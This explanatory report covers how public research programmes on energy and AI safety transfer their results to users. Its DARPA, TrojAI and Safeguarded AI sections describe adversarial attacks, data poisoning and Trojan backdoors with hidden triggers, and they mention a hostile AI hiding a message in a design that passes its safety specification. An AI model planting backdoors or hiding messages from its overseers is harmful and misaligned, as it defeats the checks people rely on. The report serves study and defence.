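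Addison Stark, a former acting program director at ARPA-E, compared large demonstrations of solar power and carbon capture. Five solar plants built with $4.6 billion in federal loan guarantees were still running in 2020. Of five government-backed projects to capture carbon from fossil-fuel plants, only the smallest had succeeded. Solar power had received decades of research money, tax credits and consistent policies, while support for carbon capture had been intermittent. But carbon capture also had serious technical problems and cost overruns, so the comparison cannot show that policy caused the difference in outcomes.

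Even with demand for better transistors, the small companies in the SWITCHES program had no obvious way to pay for the years of work needed to turn a good device into a manufacturable one. Carmakers and others already had uses for better high-voltage transistors, and the market for power electronics was growing by about 10 percent a year.

### SCALEUP and the end of Natron

ARPA-E had been trying to get money for that stage for some time. It once asked for $150 million for an "ARPA-E Trust" to deal with the problems of scaling up. In September 2020 it announced the first awards under SCALEUP, a program for larger demonstrations of technologies it had already funded. According to HigherGov, a database of federal awards, a company that had not done the original research could qualify by buying or licensing an invention from an earlier ARPA-E project.

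The first two awards went to Natron Energy, which got more than $19 million for sodium-ion batteries, and Bridger Photonics, which got about $5 million to detect methane leaks from the air, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $24 Million for Commercial Scaling of Battery and Methane Detection* (2020). Another $47 million followed, mostly for batteries and smart-grid technology, according to Energy-Storage.news' *US$47m funding from US Department of Energy for disruptive tech*. In June 2024 the Department of Energy announced a third group of projects worth more than $63 million. It said that, among the earlier projects, Natron had begun commercial-scale production in Michigan and LongPath Technologies, which detects methane leaks from nearly a mile away, had a conditional commitment for $189 million from the department's loan office. LongPath's next step therefore also depended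 on public money.

Natron then announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina. It had support from Chevron and United Airlines and expected federal subsidies, according to E&E News' *Battery maker building $1.4B ‘gigafactory’ goes out of business*. Natron closed in September 2025 because it could not get enough financing. Latitude Media reports that Natron left $25 million of orders unfilled.

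Natron had gotten further than most ARPA-E projects. It had a working battery, a factory and paying customers, and its SCALEUP award still had several months to run. But its orders were worth less than 2 percent of what the new factory would have cost. More patient investors or a policy that brought in larger orders might have saved it. Investors may also have been right to doubt that sodium-ion batteries could compete. One bankruptcy is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and it does not make SCALEUP a failure, but the program had funded the step before the one where Natron ran out of money.

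ARPA-E could not easily pay for much more. Its annual budget has ranged from around $200 million to $450 million, so a single factory like Natron's would have cost more than three years of its funding. President Trump has repeatedly tried to abolish the agency or cut it drastically. Because its budget could disappear, ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each project in the first year. This protects work already under way but makes it hard to plan a decade ahead.

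ARPA-E's newest program, FASTER, funds earlier-stage work than SCALEUP does. Launched in December 2026, it is meant to speed up funding decisions for exploratory research outside the agency's established programs, according to *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026). FASTER may well help ARPA-E find good ideas sooner, but the companies that develop them will still need someone else to pay for their factories.

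## DARPA's programs on explainable and attack-resistant AI

Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so DARPA could publish many results of its AI research as free toolkits. Two of its finished programs studied problems close to alignment. Explainable AI (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, looked for ways to help people understand an AI system's decisions. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which wound down in 2024, developed defenses against attempts to fool AI systems. The Pentagon's AI office took over some of the tools and paid for more work on them. By then, private companies were building the most capable models, and the Pentagon was a customer with no control over their training.

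### Explanations tested on people

In the mid-2010s the most accurate AI systems were often neural networks, which even their builders found hard to interpret. DARPA wanted to help the people who had to act on these systems' outputs. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the examples of an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue and an operator deciding which missions to give a self-driving vehicle. The goal was for users to have "appropriate" trust, relying on the system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

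Eleven teams from universities and companies built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Some teams modified neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers. Others used types of model that are easier to interpret, or fed varied inputs to a trained model and built a simpler one that imitated it.

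XAI was unusual in how much it tested explanations on people. Under the evaluation plan, some participants did a task with the new system and its full explanations, some with partial explanations, and some with the explanations switched off. A control group used a standard system that could not produce explanations. Switching off the explanations was useful because it ruled out a better underlying model as the cause of any difference between those participants and the ones who got explanations. The researchers measured whether people liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed the task better and knew when to trust the system.

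About 12,700 people took part in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, according to Turek, who managed the program in its second half. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but this alone proves little, since people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong, but could also take so much effort to interpret that people did worse.

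Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on software that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images and explains its decisions by showing similar examples. In one experiment, radiologists were better at predicting the software's answer than at identifying the condition. The explanations had apparently taught them how the software behaved, but this would help them catch its mistakes only if they could tell when it was wrong.

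Explainable systems were not always less accurate, although DARPA had expected them to be. A technique called Guided Zoom checks whether a network is relying on the same kind of evidence in a picture as it did in training, and corrects some of the network's errors. It raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on a set of aircraft pictures and from 82.3 to 85 percent on birds. The gains are small, but developers have less reason to reject a method that doesn't reduce accuracy.

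The program's managers considered the user studies one of its main achievements. They also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, much as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague and a patient. The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model, but produced only descriptive ones. DARPA had planned to test all the teams on common problems, then decided it would learn more by letting them try different approaches on different tasks. This gave broader evidence but made it harder to tell which team had the best method.

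The lesson about testing doesn't seem to have spread far. Researchers often call a method explainable without testing it on people, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*.

### Stickers, noise and two sets of tools

GARD dealt with deliberate attempts to deceive AI systems. An attacker can make a system misread an image by adding a pattern of noise, sometimes too faint for a person to notice. A carefully designed sticker can do the same in the physical world. Turek gave the example of a system that mistakes a tank for a school bus.

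Other attacks target the model or its data. Poisoning means tampering with the training data. Attackers can also use a model's answers to copy the model, which is called extraction, or to learn about its training data, which is called inference.

Defenses existed, but most worked only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD*. Researchers often believed that a defense would work broadly and then found that a slightly different attack defeated it. GARD therefore put much of its effort into better tests. Its testbed, Armory, works roughly like this:

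1. The tester runs a model on ordinary data and records its accuracy.
2. Armory alters the data with a known attack, and the tester runs the model again.
3. The tester switches on a defense and checks how much of the lost accuracy comes back.

Most of Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that also contains defenses. DARPA (2021) acknowledges that ART began outside GARD, which then paid to improve it. Google contributed a set of deliberately broken defenses so that researchers could practice finding the faults.

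Bruce Draper, GARD's program manager, described his plan for adoption in the Open Source Initiative interview *How to secure AI systems*. ART was for people who build AI systems, and Armory was for those who test them. If developers everywhere used ART, a new defense could reach all of them as soon as someone wrote it. Draper thought Silicon Valley had done little work on defenses because an attack on most of its AI, such as a movie recommender, would not endanger lives the way an attack on a car's brakes could.

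GARD was therefore trying to supply defenses before there was much commercial demand for them. That is a reasonable job for a public agency, but companies had little reason to adopt the tools right away.

A toolkit is easy to transition because an agency can publish code without anyone agreeing to use it. The code can reach users the program manager has never heard of, including foreign companies and students. But the software a toolkit depends on keeps changing, and the toolkit gradually stops working if nobody updates it. Someone has to pay for this maintenance after the research program ends.

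### Who used the tools after the handover

In March 2024 Turek announced that DARPA had provided some of GARD's "tools and capabilities" to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

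The office already had a program to make research tools for testing AI mature and usable enough for military programs. This program, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), funded work in the valley of death. The office had also found "widespread interest" in shared testing tools among Pentagon programs. CDAO's February 2024 presentation, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, lists ART, Armory and XAI's toolkit among JATIC's tools. JATIC initially focused on systems that classify images or find objects in them.

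The tools have since fared very differently:

| Tool | Origin | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Armory | GARD | Last release in June 2024; 3 downloads a week in spring 2026 |
| ART | Outside GARD, which helped develop it | About 9,400 downloads a week in March 2025; still active |
| HEART | A selection from ART, adapted for military testers | Part of JATIC |
| XAI Toolkit | Explainable AI | New Pentagon contract in November 2024; still in a JATIC guide in May 2026 |

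Armory looks abandoned, at least in public. Its developer, Two Six Technologies, archived the original code in 2024 and moved to a successor partly funded by DARPA and a JATIC contract, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*. The successor had twelve releases in less than a year, but piwheels' *armory-library*, a release history, shows none after June 26, 2024. depscope's *armory-library* still listed the same version in its spring 2026 download figures.

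ART is doing much better. The download figure comes from Cloudsmith's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. About 6,000 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub by June 2026, according to releasealert.dev's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. But ART existed before GARD and is now hosted by a Linux Foundation group, so it might have survived without DARPA. IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* gives military testers a smaller set of ART's methods, along with guides and an interface that requires little programming. HEART may have made Armory less necessary.

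Kitware, a company that had worked on XAI from early on, brought that program's toolkit into JATIC. Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue developing the toolkit and a second tool. OpenTeams' May 2026 guide, *Using JATIC tools*, includes the part of the toolkit that highlights which areas of an image most influenced a model's answer. The guide does not include HEART or Armory, though it may not cover everything JATIC offers.

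Download counts are a rough measure. Automated systems inflate them by downloading software repeatedly, while public counts miss copies of JATIC's tools that military staff can get from a restricted site. A few people testing an important weapon could also matter more than thousands of students. Still, the contracts show only that the Pentagon paid for further development, and downloading ART doesn't mean using it. Better evidence would be a military program that used one of these tools to find a weakness and then fixed it, but none of the published descriptions of JATIC's tools mentions such a program.

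In August 2025 the Pentagon placed its Chief Digital and AI Office under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). DARPA and the office that receives its tools now had the same boss, Emil Michael. That could make handovers easier, but the office still has to persuade the programs that buy and operate AI systems to use the tools. In November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

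### Models that the Pentagon buys

When DARPA's XAI program ended in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, its managers thought that fears of an AI catastrophe had largely faded. The Pentagon now gives its staff commercial models through a service called GenAI.mil, which started with Google's Gemini. AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology specialists, reports that the head of the Pentagon's AI office said Grok and ChatGPT would follow.

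This weakened the assumption behind much of the work in both programs that the adopter could change the model or at least look inside it. A military laboratory that trains its own system to recognize tanks can use ART to make it more robust. If the same laboratory rents a chatbot, it can test the chatbot's answers and filter its inputs and outputs, but only the developer can retrain it. Many of the strongest attacks also require access to the model's internal numbers, called weights. Guided Zoom has a similar problem because it requires knowing what evidence the model relied on in training.

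The older tools are still useful because the armed forces still need vision systems for drones and surveillance, which were JATIC's focus. But these tools don't let the Pentagon choose the defenses inside a frontier model.

XAI's experimental method may have remained more useful than its software. A customer can compare how well people do a task with and without a chatbot's explanations, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. Such a study could show that fluent explanations make users trust wrong answers, though not how the model reached those answers. The AI office said in 2024 that generative AI had made it more important to test people and AI together.

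The Pentagon could also influence AI companies as a customer. In June 2026 Michael argued that these companies have a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A Senate bill from October would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon could learn more about the models it buys from the required reports, but companies would still choose their own defenses because the guidance would be voluntary.

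Google took part in GARD, and its researchers may have applied some of what they learned to the company's products. Such transition is hard to trace because a company can use an idea without using the toolkit or mentioning the program.

### TrojAI and models from outside

A third program, TrojAI, was designed from the start for buyers who do not train their own models. It began in 2020 at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies much as DARPA does for the military. Its goal was to detect Trojans, hidden backdoors that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker could poison the training data of a system that detects hackers so that the system ignores any traffic containing a secret pattern.

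Ordinary tests usually miss a Trojan because they don't contain the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find one. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, which is quick but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger, which takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful in the program's competitions.

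The two methods also helped find accidental flaws, such as when a model has learned to associate cows with grass. This makes them relevant to alignment even when nobody has attacked the model. But a method that worked on images often failed on language and needed substantial changes. Removing Trojans remained an unsolved problem, because defenders could reduce the danger but could not be sure the model was clean.

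XAI contributed to this work while both programs were running. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helped people search TrojAI's models for possible triggers. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time. They also found that an attacker could exploit a backdoor without the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could use it.

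Trojans were much harder to detect in large language models. TrojAI could begin work on these models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, three years into the program. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are "obsolete" for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers are subtler and can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. They recommend that organizations have a dedicated red team or a certification body test AI before deploying it in critical systems. Those testers would need the developer's permission to look for a Trojan in the weights of a closed model.

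## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: a planned route to adoption that was dropped

Hidden flaws in large AI models are so hard to find that some researchers look for ways to use such models without trusting them. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA began in 2024, took this approach. Engineers would keep a powerful model locked in a secure facility, use it to design small control systems for things like power grids, and deploy only those that came with a mathematical proof of safety. ARIA hoped that a few demonstrations would persuade AI companies and governments to use powerful AI only in this way. It gave up this plan between late 2025 and May 2026, before it had carried out any of these demonstrations. The programme now works mainly on tools for proving that software is secure.

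### From model to proof

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that tests cannot cover every question users might put to an AI system. Dalrymple wanted an upper limit on the probability of harm that would hold in every situation the system might plausibly face.

He wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with co-authors including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper describes three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. ARIA called its version a "gatekeeper".

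Suppose an AI system decides every hour whether to run the pump that fills a town's water tank:

1. **Model.** The tank holds 100 cubic meters. The pump adds 12 an hour when it is on, and the town uses between 2 and 10. Engineers put the chance that use leaves this range at any time in a year, perhaps because a pipe bursts, at less than 1 in 10,000.
2. **Specification.** The chance that the tank runs dry or overflows in a year must be less than 1 in 10,000.
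3. **Certificate.** The AI system comes with a proof that a level between 30 and 70 will stay there as long as use is normal. Below 40 the system always runs the pump, so the level rises by 2 to 10. Above 60 it always stops the pump, so the level falls by 2 to 10. In between it can do either, for instance to wait for cheap electricity, and the level moves by at most 10.
4. **Check.** A small, separately verified program confirms that in all three cases an hour that starts between 30 and 70 also ends there. The same is then true of the next hour, and of every hour after that.

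A proof about a neural network that balances a national grid would be far harder to find. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so even an untrustworthy AI model could search for one. Other AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change.

The gatekeeper could also check actions while the system was running. Before each action, it would have to confirm that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If it could not confirm this in time, the backup would take over. For the water tank, the backup could be an ordinary float switch.

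### Doubts about the world model

If pipes burst more often than the engineers thought, the proof about the water tank is still valid, but the town may run out of water. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, worried that the approach just moves the uncertainty from the AI system to the world model.

Dalrymple replied that the science behind critical infrastructure is fairly simple and well tested, even if the best designs are too complicated for anyone to understand. The model also doesn't have to predict everything. It might be good enough to prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent, even though nobody can forecast the weather 15 years ahead. This answer works better for pumps and power lines than for supply chains, which depend on people's decisions. Dalrymple also thought that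 thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists might have to audit a model of everything we know about the Earth.

A hostile AI system could also meet the specification and still do something unwanted, such as hiding a message in the design of a face mask. Dalrymple proposes adding tiebreakers, perhaps 50, until only one design is best and the AI system has no choices left. He estimated that tasks people could specify this tightly generate about 5 to 12 percent of GDP, which is a large market but leaves out most of what companies want from AI.

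When Dalrymple first outlined this kind of system in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years. Connor Leahy, another prominent figure in AI safety, thought 30 to 60 years was more likely. Dalrymple now considers even five to ten years too slow, because the method would have to be ready today to control the most dangerous systems.

### Why rivals were supposed to cooperate

Dalrymple expected skeptics to say that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that AI systems built to meet such a specification would not be competitive, and that companies would choose ordinary AI anyway. He designed each part of the programme to answer one of these objections. The first part would build open-source tools for writing models and checking proofs. The second would do the machine learning, and the third would get at least one organization to use a safeguarded system in its daily operations.

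ARIA sensibly looked for customers in industries that had held back from AI because it was unreliable, and where better control could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A proof of safety would be a selling point there. After early feedback, ARIA also began working with possible users earlier than planned so that their needs could shape the tools.

A power company could adopt a safeguarded controller without changing how anyone else used AI. But the larger goal would require frontier developers and their governments to agree to use their most powerful models only inside such systems, possibly for more than a decade. During that time, they would give up most of the profits from unrestricted AI and check each other's proofs to make sure nobody cheated.

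Dalrymple used a simple game to explain why they might agree. Two rivals each choose between caution, which means using only safeguarded systems, and racing ahead with unrestricted AI. The table shows the first player's expected payoff, from 0 (a catastrophic accident) to 1 (winning the race without an accident).

| | The rival is cautious | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The first player is cautious** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
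| **The first player races** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each side does better by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious or races, so each has reason to be cautious only if it believes the other will be too. The numbers are based on the assumptions that safeguarded systems earn about 17 percent of what unrestricted AI would and that the restrictions last ten years.

The demonstrations were meant to change what people believed about these costs. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple supposed that people currently expected the restrictions to last 30 years and safeguarded AI to earn only 3 percent. Under those expectations, two cautious rivals would do worse than two racing ones. He thought that after a successful programme people might expect the restrictions to last 13 years and safeguarded AI to earn 6 percent, which would be just enough to make mutual caution stable.

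Dalrymple also assumes in the game that racing has a 50 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe. He chose that figure as the least confident value and did not claim to have measured the risk. If his other numbers stay the same, racing becomes the better choice even against a cautious rival once the risk falls below about 34 percent. The plan therefore depended on companies and governments believing that unrestricted AI was extremely dangerous, and a well-run power grid would not have convinced them of that.

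### The £18 million grant

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning work to a single new or existing nonprofit in Britain. Its April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, which would have three and a half months to prepare full bids. ARIA also warned that it might ultimately fund nobody. The main call followed in June, with £18 million for one winner and a deadline of October 1.

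ARIA thought the results could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it cared a great deal about who would control them. Companies and universities could not run the work themselves, although a leading AI company could set up a separate nonprofit to do so. In its June call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA gave applicants up to ten pages for their technical plans and up to 40 for governance, security and finances. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere.

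In a technical question that turned out to be important, ARIA asked applicants to predict how much of their progress would come from their own work and how much from general improvements in AI.

Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably not choose any of the teams. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities ARIA planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) made this public on November 28.

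Dalrymple also narrowed the mathematical work. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, reports that all but a few of the theory teams were now separate from the main project and could do whatever they wanted. This did not necessarily end their funding, since ARIA's *Funded projects* later listed at least 11 theory projects as still active.

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the next round of applications in physical industries. The programme had assumed that developers might not release high-risk models openly, in which case a gatekeeper could have been a safer way to offer access to them. ARIA concluded that this assumption was false, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

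The cancelled round would have built on work with prospective users. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and was developing tools with industrial partners. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them.

### Cybersecurity first

Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme in 2026, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, took over as director. In May she published a new thesis. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme changed course because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to the toolkit instead.

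| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Much cheaper proofs, so that society is harder to attack |
| First users | Operators of power grids, supply chains and similar systems | Builders of security-critical software |
| Machine learning | A nonprofit adapts frontier models | Developers improve the models themselves |
| Role of frontier developers | Accept limits on how they use their models | Train models on the toolkit's tasks if they want to |

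The toolkit is meant for large numbers of AI agents that write software and prove things about it, while people would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Its central component is Kolm, a database that checks proofs as agents build them together. Kolm will be able to import proofs from Lean, an existing proof assistant.

In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof of security. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand skilled hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

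ARIA opened a call for cybersecurity projects in May 2026. Teams that build and verify software could get £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and a red team £2 million to £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). The builders work in eight-week cycles, and the red team attacks what they produce. ARIA also judges applicants on whether they can get their results adopted at large scale, for example through a spinout or a partnership.

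The programme has few results so far. By December 2026 ARIA had not announced the first winners, although it was already accepting further proposals. The theory teams were due to finish a mathematical "thesis" of several hundred pages in September. Kolm was at a very early stage when Dalrymple discussed it that summer, and he expected usable tools at the end of 2027, when the programme also ends.

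### Will AI developers use the toolkit?

Dalrymple hopes frontier developers will train their models on the toolkit's tasks. Developers need difficult tasks with reliable grading, and a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than software tests are. Better models would then make the toolkit more useful, giving developers another reason to train on it.

This is a much easier request than the one in the 2024 plan. A company can download the tasks without needing a rival or a government to act, and training on them gives it a more capable model. But a developer that trains on the tasks has not agreed to any limit on how it deploys that model. Being good at proving things about firewalls also doesn't make a model pursue what its users intend.

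ARIA may be late, too. Anthropic did not need ARIA's toolkit for the October 2026 proofs, which used the existing proof checker Rocq. Start-ups are also entering the field. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

ARIA says its programmes should pursue things that are unlikely to happen without it. Proofs about ordinary software now fit that description less well than proofs about power grids or medical devices, where the world model is a large part of the work. ARIA has moved its first applications toward software, where companies are already active. It has reasonable grounds, since cyberattacks are an urgent problem and software projects produce results quickly. The theory teams are still working on physical systems,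 and Ammann wants to return to those systems as the tools improve.

### Good management and a smaller ambition

Stopping the £18 million grant looks like good management. The grant would have used almost a third of the budget on work due to last until the end of 2027, in a field where a year's progress had already disrupted the plan. But some applicants had spent months on proposals that ARIA then did not need.

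Anthropic's results support Dalrymple's prediction about proofs. Claude found the proofs without a specialized nonprofit, just over a year after ARIA stopped the competition. The results are weaker evidence about the rest of the cancelled work, which included turning scientific knowledge into world models and training controllers that could meet a specification. Proving that a power grid stays stable, for example, requires a model of the weather, the equipment and the customers, in addition to the model of a computer needed to prove that a program never crashes.

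ARIA had also planned for the nonprofit to maintain the toolkit's code from autumn 2027, a job that better AI models do not automatically take over. DARPA's Armory shows what can happen to public software when its funding ends, and Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance and governance among her open questions.

The programme has retreated from trying to change how companies deploy frontier AI. In November 2025 ARIA said that its conviction in the vision was unchanged, but six months later the new thesis put resilience ahead of an international agreement. Dalrymple said more bluntly in his podcast interview that everything he had done from 2022 to 2025 depended on international coordination, which he no longer thought feasible. One reason he gave was that China was trying to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, so its leaders had less reason to accept a slowdown. Another was that people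 had come to see AI as less dangerous.

Dalrymple has become much more optimistic. He now puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5 percent and expects many AI systems to be well aligned. These systems could use ARIA's tools to prove things to each other and work together against the rogue systems he also expects. He admits that he can't share his evidence with others, since it comes largely from long conversations with AI models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* disputes the broader view among some researchers that most of the alignment problem has been solved.

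If Dalrymple's optimism is wrong, the original plan was aimed at a more serious problem than the new one is. It might still have failed, because ARIA had no authority over American or Chinese developers, and its case for cooperation depended on their being more afraid than they were. But ARIA dropped the plan because of a forecast, so nobody learned whether a working gatekeeper would have changed any developer's mind.

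The new plan also depends more on alignment than the old one did. A proof checker cannot detect whether an AI model has helped to write a misleading specification. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's benefits depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, and she is watching whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves. Safeguarded AI leaves developing those methods to others, including researchers supported by the Alignment Project, a separate British grant fund.

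## The UK's Alignment Project: public grants with AI developers among the funders

The Alignment Project pays researchers in several countries to work on AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful AI models before their release, launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first 60 awards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers, so the research is partly funded by some of the companies that would have to adopt its results. None of these companies seems to have publicly reported using a result so far.

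### The money and the first 60 grants

The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists two technology companies among the Alignment Project's original backers: Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The others were British and Canadian public bodies, including ARIA, along with philanthropies and investors. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. Google DeepMind is not a funder, although one of the fund's seven advisers does research there.

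OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The government's announcements give no figures for Anthropic or Microsoft.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of those submitted. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average around £450,000. Most projects were planned to last between six months and two years.

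In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn called £27 million a "rounding error" compared with the trillions going into AI development. The gap matters a lot for methods that must be tested by training a large model, but less for mathematics, where an average grant could pay several people for a year or more.

### Credits, advisers and investors

Besides cash, the fund offers grantees cloud computing and credits for querying commercial models, which let university researchers run larger experiments than they could normally afford. A developer is more likely to believe a result from a large experiment than from a tiny one. But many alignment methods require retraining the model, and the credits do not let researchers retrain a closed one.

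The institute also gives each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", one of its experts, who helps to improve the proposal. If the project wins a grant, the sponsor and the researchers typically talk every month. This is probably the most useful kind of support for getting a method adopted, because the institute already works with the developers whose models it tests, so a sponsor may know what a developer could use and whom to tell. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it had strengthened the companies' safeguards.

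For-profit applicants can get venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the company. A start-up with paying customers could maintain its software for years. But investors will favor methods that sell, and a method that makes models safer but more expensive to train may not sell.

The fund's published terms do not require any developer to try a grantee's method. HACMS worked with Boeing, but a grantee of the Alignment Project has to find a partner without the fund's help.

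### Three projects and what a developer would have to change

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. Suppose a model gives out dangerous instructions in one conversation in a million. A test of 100,000 conversations would miss the problem about 90% of the time, yet a popular chatbot might fail this way every day. Jiang wants to estimate such rates with statistical tools that other fields use for rare events (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

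A developer could add this analysis to its safety tests without retraining anything. The institute, which also publishes the testing software Inspect, could use it, so the method has a possible adopter outside the companies. The developer faces a harder decision if the estimated failure rate is too high, because it then has to fix the model or hold back its release.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on Energy Conserving Descent, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Training can end in many different solutions, and current optimizers make it hard to predict which one a model will reach. With Energy Conserving Descent, the solutions follow a known probability distribution, which a developer could in principle use to make well-behaved solutions more likely.

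To find out, the developer would have to replace a central part of its training system. It might also have to alter the model's attention blocks, which relate different parts of a text to each other. Small trials would be cheap, but a full-size training run with an unfamiliar optimizer would be expensive and risky. The researchers are also testing whether changing the attention blocks speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, a company would have a commercial reason to adopt the work, though it might use it only to train faster and ignore the part about steering models toward safety.

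LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, asks for the biggest change. Its Scientist AI has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system tracks where its data came from and how trustworthy each source is. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden goals.

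A developer that adopted the whole design would be building a different kind of AI system, at a time when companies are making their models more autonomous. A developer could perhaps adopt only the source tracking, which would change how it prepares training data but not what it sells. That would still count as transition, but a much smaller one than LawZero hopes for.

Many of the grants are still running, so it is too early to count the lack of documented uptake against these projects. But the record of similar work is not encouraging. Resolution, a nonprofit Irving co-founded in 2026, says no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

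Irving hopes to change this by having his researchers show, in a proof or a small experiment, that one training algorithm fails where another works. They would then tell developers to scale up the better one and "replicate it on your stack", meaning the company's own training system. Outsiders cannot see many parts of that system, so they cannot tune the method for it, and the developer would have to do much of the work between demonstration and routine use. Irving also thinks the safer algorithms may be slower and more expensive.

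### Who chose the projects and who can use the results

Applications had to satisfy five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and a capable team. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, an actionable proposal had to describe how its findings might be used and give some thought to the needs of industry or regulators. This requirement is a basic form of the transition planning that GAO wanted DARPA to review.

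The institute's research sponsors judged the initial applications. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The sponsors could not sit on the panel because they might have favored the projects they had helped with.

Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. The guidance does not say whether any developer has a seat on the selection board. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant did not influence selection and only paid for more of the projects reviewers had already vetted. The timing supports this, because applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had backed the fund from the beginning, so it had more opportunity to influence selection, but there is no public evidence that it did.

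Bengio's position is also awkward, because he advises the fund on its direction and his nonprofit won a grant. The institute says its reviewers take conflicts of interest into account, and the advisers' role is to guide the research focus. Still, outsiders cannot easily check how the reviewers handled this case.

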